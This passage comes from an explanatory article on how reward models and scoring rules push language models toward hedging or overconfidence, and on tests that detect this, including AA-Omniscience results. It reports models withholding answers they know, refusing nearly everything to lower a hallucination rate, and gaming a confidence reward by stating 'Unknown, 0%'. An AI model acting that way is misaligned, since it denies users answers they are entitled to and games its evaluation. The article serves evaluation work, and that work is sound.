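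Pessimism is useful when the developer wants the cautious answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of the prompts. The version with evenly spaced values did so on 32% when they ranked answers by the mean, but on 13% when they used the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness for harmless prompts stayed at 66%. The jailbreak test didn't measure how the pessimistic score treats a refusal or a vague reply to a harmless but divisive question, where one would expect a problem based on the table.

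The benefits for ordinary answers are less clear. When Wang and colleagues used the second rule in the table to choose the best of several answers, accuracy improved by less than 0.4 points in every setting. Fang and colleagues found that answers selected using lower percentiles got higher scores from a separate reward model. But that model also gives a single score, so it too may give higher scores to compromise answers.

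If the developer knows which group a user belongs to, maximising the value to that group makes a committed answer optimal again. Cat people get A and dog people get B, and each answer has a value of 1 to the person who reads it. This method suits only matters of taste. On a factual question, users who wrongly believe the strike was in 1980 would get a confident confirmation of their mistake instead of a hedge.

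Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to use a set of reward models after training a separate policy on each. The system can show the user several answers, let the user choose a perspective, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice keeps answers varied, but in the pet example its average value is only 0.5, less than that of C. The system can also merge the answers into one consensus statement, which may be another answer like C. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues, but warn that the framing of an apparently neutral answer can hide bias.

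### Reward models that favour confidence

Averaging over raters can favour noncommittal answers, but many reward models penalize open expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average rewards of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements that stress certainty and −1.86 for statements that express doubt.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence by adding either a high or a low confidence rating to the same answer. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether raters had preferred or rejected the answer. Language models also stated high confidence more often after training on human preferences than before it.

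They proposed two remedies. One fine-tunes the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on preferred answers and the reverse on rejected ones. With Llama3-8B on grade-school maths, this reduced calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

r + 2(r − m)(c − 0.5),

where r is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, m is a running average of such scores, and c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. It also improved calibration in their tests, but its optimal report is a bluff. The reward changes linearly with c, so the model does best by stating 100% whenever it expects an above-average score and 0% whenever it expects a below-average one. The linear score for rain forecasts had the same flaw.

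Newer reward models still have the bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five favoured the direct one over the hedged one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

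This bias doesn't reliably cancel the reward for compromise, because a confident generality such as "both make wonderful companions" can avoid the penalty without offending either group.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference as a direction p of length 1, and removed that direction from each new activation h:

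h − α(p·h)p.

With α = 1, this removes the direction completely. Afterwards, the models favoured direct wording on questions they could judge correctly and hedged wording on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

When they applied the same method to ratings of low, medium and high confidence, the right strength varied by model. For one model, full removal raised the correlation between the top-scoring rating and whether the answer was correct from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half strength left it unchanged. The correction can therefore remove real information about whether the answer is right, so a developer has to tune its strength for each reward model on questions with known answers.

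## Testing a model and its objective for hedging

A developer can also use questions with known answers to test whether an objective rewards hedging and whether a model trained on it has learned to hedge. A single reply is rarely enough to tell, because a model may write "I don't know" whether it is withholding an answer or has none. Most of the checks below therefore compare what the model reports with what it could have reported.

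### Before training, score canned replies

In the easiest check, which needs no model, the designer writes a few replies by hand, runs them through the grader and sees which one scores best. She can invent cases with known odds so that she knows which reply is honest. For example, she could write ten newspaper cuttings, six of which date a strike to 1920, and then draw the true year at random with a 60% chance of 1920.

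Suppose a grader gives 1 point to any reply that contains the right year, deducts 0.2 from any reply that names a year but expresses doubt, and gives 0.5 to a vague paragraph because nothing in it is false. The table shows average scores in three cases, where the most likely answer has a 90%, 60% or 20% chance of being right and the three most likely answers together have a 98%, 95% or 45% chance, respectively.

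| Canned reply | 90% | 60% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer with its probability | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Best answer, stated as certain | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| List of the three likeliest answers | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Vague paragraph | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The honest reply never scores highest. If the designer divides the credit for a list by its length, lists fall to a third of their score, but the guess stated with certainty then scores highest at 90% and 60%. She therefore has to score every reply again after each change to the objective.

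Scoring one extracted year and its stated probability by correctness plus Brier does better. If replies without a single year get 0, the honest reply has the highest average in every column, at 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04. The sure guess, counted as 100% confident, averages 0.80, 0.20 and −0.60. At 90%, the sure guess scores only 0.01 less than the honest reply, so the designer should expect some overstated confidence there.

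Testing several levels of belief is useful because a vague reply that scores best may be honest when the model is 20% confident, but is a hedge when it is 90% confident. When the output is a single number, the test compares the average with the most likely value.

This check covers only the replies somebody thought of. The list above doesn't include "Unknown, 0%", the reply some models learned when a confidence reward gave credit for giving up. Training software can rescale the grader's scores, so the designer should run groups of canned replies through the actual training code as well.

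### Why calibration error misses a hedger

After training, developers often start with calibration error. Splitting up the Brier score shows what this leaves out.

Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Let group k contain a share wₖ of the cases, with stated probability pₖ and observed frequency oₖ, and let o be the overall base rate. The earlier formula for the expected Brier score holds within each group, with the observed frequency in place of the belief:

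(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The average of oₖ over all cases is o, and the average of oₖ² is o² plus the variance of the group frequencies. The average of oₖ(1 − oₖ) is therefore o(1 − o) minus that variance, which gives

Brier score = sum of wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − sum of wₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second measures resolution, which lowers the score. The last term is the uncertainty in the base rate, which no forecaster can change.

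Suppose three forecasters predict the same set of events, half of which happen. Flat always says 50%. Sharp can tell events with a 90% chance from events with a 10% chance, and says 90% and 10%. Muted knows as much as Sharp but says 70% and 30%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sharp | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
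| Muted | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Flat may have no information, or it may have all the information Sharp has and leave it out of its answers. Its calibration is perfect in both cases. Muted hedges less than Flat does in the second case, but has a calibration error of 20 percentage points. A developer who selects models by calibration error alone would therefore prefer a model that hedges completely to one that hedges partly.

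Muted's forecasts are also easy to correct, since a user can read 70% as 90%. Foster and Hart (2026) prove a general version of this in *Proper Calibeating*. For any proper score, the loss is the sum of miscalibration and a remainder called refinement, which for the Brier score is base-rate uncertainty minus resolution. Refinement is the lowest loss achievable by relabelling the groups, and the best new label is always the group's observed frequency. Flat has only one group, so relabelling can't improve its forecasts.

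Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the outcomes are. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the subject.

Low resolution doesn't show whether a model is hedging or ignorant, and small samples distort both calibration and resolution. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 60% confidence on each of ten questions, the observed frequency will differ from 60% by 12 points on average, through luck alone. The same chance variation inflates resolution, because it makes groups of questions with different stated confidence look more different from one another than they are. Two calibrated forecasters can also swap ranks under a different score, as Foster and Hart show with an example, so a close comparison should use a second proper score.

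### Compare the spread of predictions with the spread of targets

For a model that outputs one number, an unusually narrow spread of predictions is a warning sign. Suppose half the strikes in a test set happened in 1920 and half in 1980, so the true years have a standard deviation of 30 years. For each strike, the available information gives one of the two years a 60% chance, and that year is correct 60% of the time.

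| Model | Predictions | Standard deviation | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no information | 1950 | 0 | Undefined |
| Averages the two years | 1944 or 1956 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Names the likelier year | 1920 or 1980 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Picks a year at random | 1920 or 1980 | 30 | 0 |

The correlation between predictions and targets reflects how much the model has learned, and the spread of the predictions reflects how the model turns that into an answer. If the model averages, its predictions still correlate with the targets but have a narrow spread, and many of them fall where no target ever does. The correlation is weak or absent when the model has learned too little, whatever the spread.

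Under squared error, the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the targets should equal the correlation between them, as Subich and colleagues showed for weather forecasts. Here that ratio is 6/30, or 0.2, so the averaging model is doing what its loss rewards. A ratio well below the correlation means the model shrinks its predictions more than the loss requires, which longer or better training may fix.

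A wide spread of predictions is weak evidence that a model isn't hedging, since random guesses can vary widely too. A few extreme targets can also dominate a standard deviation, so it helps to plot the distributions of both predictions and targets. If the user wants a mean, as with ratings or demand, a narrow spread isn't a problem.

### Compare the model with a constant and with silence

A model should score better than a forecast that never changes. For a yes-or-no event, the best constant forecast is the base rate o, which has a Brier score of o(1 − o). If a fault occurs in 2% of cases, this score is 0.0196. A model that scores 0.0190 looks excellent but is barely better than the constant forecast.

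For written answers, the equivalent baseline is a model that always says "I don't know", which scores 0 under the usual penalty schemes. A score well below zero means the model answers too often given the penalty for wrong answers. A score near zero can come from hedging, ignorance, or gains and losses that cancel, so the developer also needs the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

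An audit needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 questions without supporting evidence, where the correct response is always to abstain. A model that had learned only to refuse would get full marks on it. A separate 50-question test in the same paper did include answerable questions, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini refused 10% of those when instructed to abstain if evidence was lacking.

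The constant can also mislead if the developer calculates the base rate from the test outcomes, because the constant then contains information that the model never had. The training data are a fairer source for the base rate.

### Split the results by difficulty

Suppose two models each abstain on 30% of questions. The first abstains on 5% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, and the second abstains on 30% of both. Only the first model's abstentions depend on whether it is likely to be right.

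Difficulty should be measured for the model being tested, not for people. The developer can have the version from before abstention training attempt each question several times, then sort the questions by how often it succeeds. If the trained model abstains on questions that the earlier version nearly always solved, that suggests hedging. A model whose answering has collapsed abstains on questions of every difficulty, including these. If the model abstains mainly on questions that the earlier version never solved, it more likely lacks the knowledge.

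Chance can put a question in the wrong one of these groups. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly will get it right in four attempts out of four 41% of the time. The model then looks certain to answer correctly, although it should abstain if the threshold for answering is 90% confidence. More attempts per question reduce this problem. Training may also have damaged what the model knew, so when the model appears to hedge, the developer should ask it for a guess to check whether it still knows the answer.

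### Accuracy at different levels of coverage

If a model states its confidence, the developer can test its judgement at every confidence threshold. She sorts the answers from most to least confident and keeps only those above the threshold. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers she keeps. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, and risk is the share that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage across all thresholds gives a risk–coverage curve.

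The table describes an invented model that gets 60 of 100 questions right. In the last two columns, each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses L points.

| Answers kept | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% | 36 | 32 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 83% | 40 | 20 |
| 80 | 57 | 23 | 71% | 34 | −12 |
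| 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 20 | −60 |

If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were correct, selective accuracy would be about 60% in every row. Instead it falls steeply from 100%, which shows that this model tends to give higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones.

A model that gave only the first 20 answers would have perfect accuracy, but it would be hedging, because 30 of the next 40 answers would also have been right. It should give about 60 answers at L = 1 and about 40 at L = 3. Selective accuracy therefore means little unless coverage is reported with it.

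The curve depends only on the order of the answers, so it wouldn't change if a model lowered every 90% to 70% and kept that order. Muted would pass this test and fail the calibration test, so the developer needs both tests.

### Change the stakes

Testers can ask a model the same questions while varying the penalty for wrong answers stated in the prompt. The information stored in the model stays the same between runs, so a systematic change in its answers reflects a change in how it reports that information. As the penalty rises, a well-behaved model drops its least reliable answers first.

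A model may be hedging if it stays vague or silent when told that errors carry no penalty. If it answers at zero penalty and most answers are wrong, its silence at higher penalties reflected a lack of knowledge. If most are right, the developer should compare their accuracy with the threshold L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for an error, before calling the silence evasive. Withholding an answer that is 80% likely to be right is correct at L = 9, where the threshold is 90%, but is hedging at L = 1, where the threshold is 50%.

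Models responded too little to stated penalties in the experiments by Kalai, Mohamadi and their colleagues, which is a reason for caution here. A model that doesn't react may have nothing to adjust, or it may be bad at following the rule. Asking it to calculate the threshold separately helps to distinguish these explanations. Some prompts should also contain an irrelevant number in place of the penalty, in case any extra instruction changes how often the model abstains.

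### Ask for a best guess after each abstention

The most direct check is to ask, after every "I don't know", for the answer the model would give if it had to choose. After a vague reply about a date, the developer asks for the exact year. If L = 3, the threshold is 75%, so the model was withholding answers it should have given if these guesses are right 85% of the time, but was wise to abstain if they are right only 10% of the time.

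Kalai and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA came close to this, and only about one in ten of the model's extra guesses was right.

Average accuracy can hide hedging, though. Suppose the guesses are right 40% of the time. The model may have had a 40% chance on every question, in which case abstaining was right at L = 3. Or it may have known 40% of the answers and had no idea about the rest, in which case 40% of the abstentions were evasive. Asking for a confidence level with each guess, and checking accuracy among the most confident guesses, helps separate the two cases.

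The follow-up question also gives the model a second chance to think, so it may find an answer it didn't have before. Asking for a second attempt on questions it did answer measures how much a retry alone helps. With four options, a model that doesn't know the answers would still get about 25% right by guessing. A failed guess is weaker evidence of ignorance than a successful one is of knowledge, because a model that has collapsed into one kind of reply may keep giving it even when a probe of its activations shows that it still represents the difference between the cases.

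### Where leading models stand

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

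The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which is the abstention scheme with L = 1. The test's hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

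When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Such a model would rank much lower now. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

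Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 reached that result in very different ways. The leaderboard lists Carbon's hallucination rate and Fable's accuracy, and the entries marked "about" are calculated from the two formulas.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | About 22% | About 10% | About 69% | 46 |

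Fable had the highest accuracy on that leaderboard, either because it had more knowledge or because it gave more of it in its answers, but Carbon made far fewer errors. Fable would be the better choice for users who consider an error less than about half as bad as a right answer is good, and Carbon would be better for everyone else.

Newer OpenAI models also guess often. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the hallucination rate in November was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. On the older question set, the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fewer errors without a loss of right answers is better evidence of improved judgement than a low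 hallucination rate alone. The 51% and the 59% come from different question sets, so they don't show that the newer Astra guesses more.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the October leaderboard, at 4%. A month earlier, on the old questions, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, was first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 1%. A model can get such a low rate by refusing nearly everything, and refusing questions it could have answered also lowers its rate. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 20.

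| Change in behaviour | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| Withholds 30 correct answers | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 10 |
| Learns 10 answers it used to decline | 70 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 50 |

Withholding correct answers cuts the rate almost in half, even though the number of errors stays the same. Learning new answers raises the rate because it leaves fewer questions in the denominator. A high rate in a very knowledgeable model is therefore partly due to the small number of questions it didn't answer correctly.

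The same quirk affects the company's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that answers every question and is right 70% of the time gets 7.0 of those 15 points. If it refused a random quarter of the questions, it would get about 7.9, even though its score on the test would fall from 40 to 30. A designer who included random refusals among the canned replies would discover this before training a model on the index.

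For the 37% of questions that Gemini 4 Carbon didn't fully answer, these figures also can't show whether it lacked answers or withheld some. To find out, someone would have to ask it for a best guess on each question it declined.
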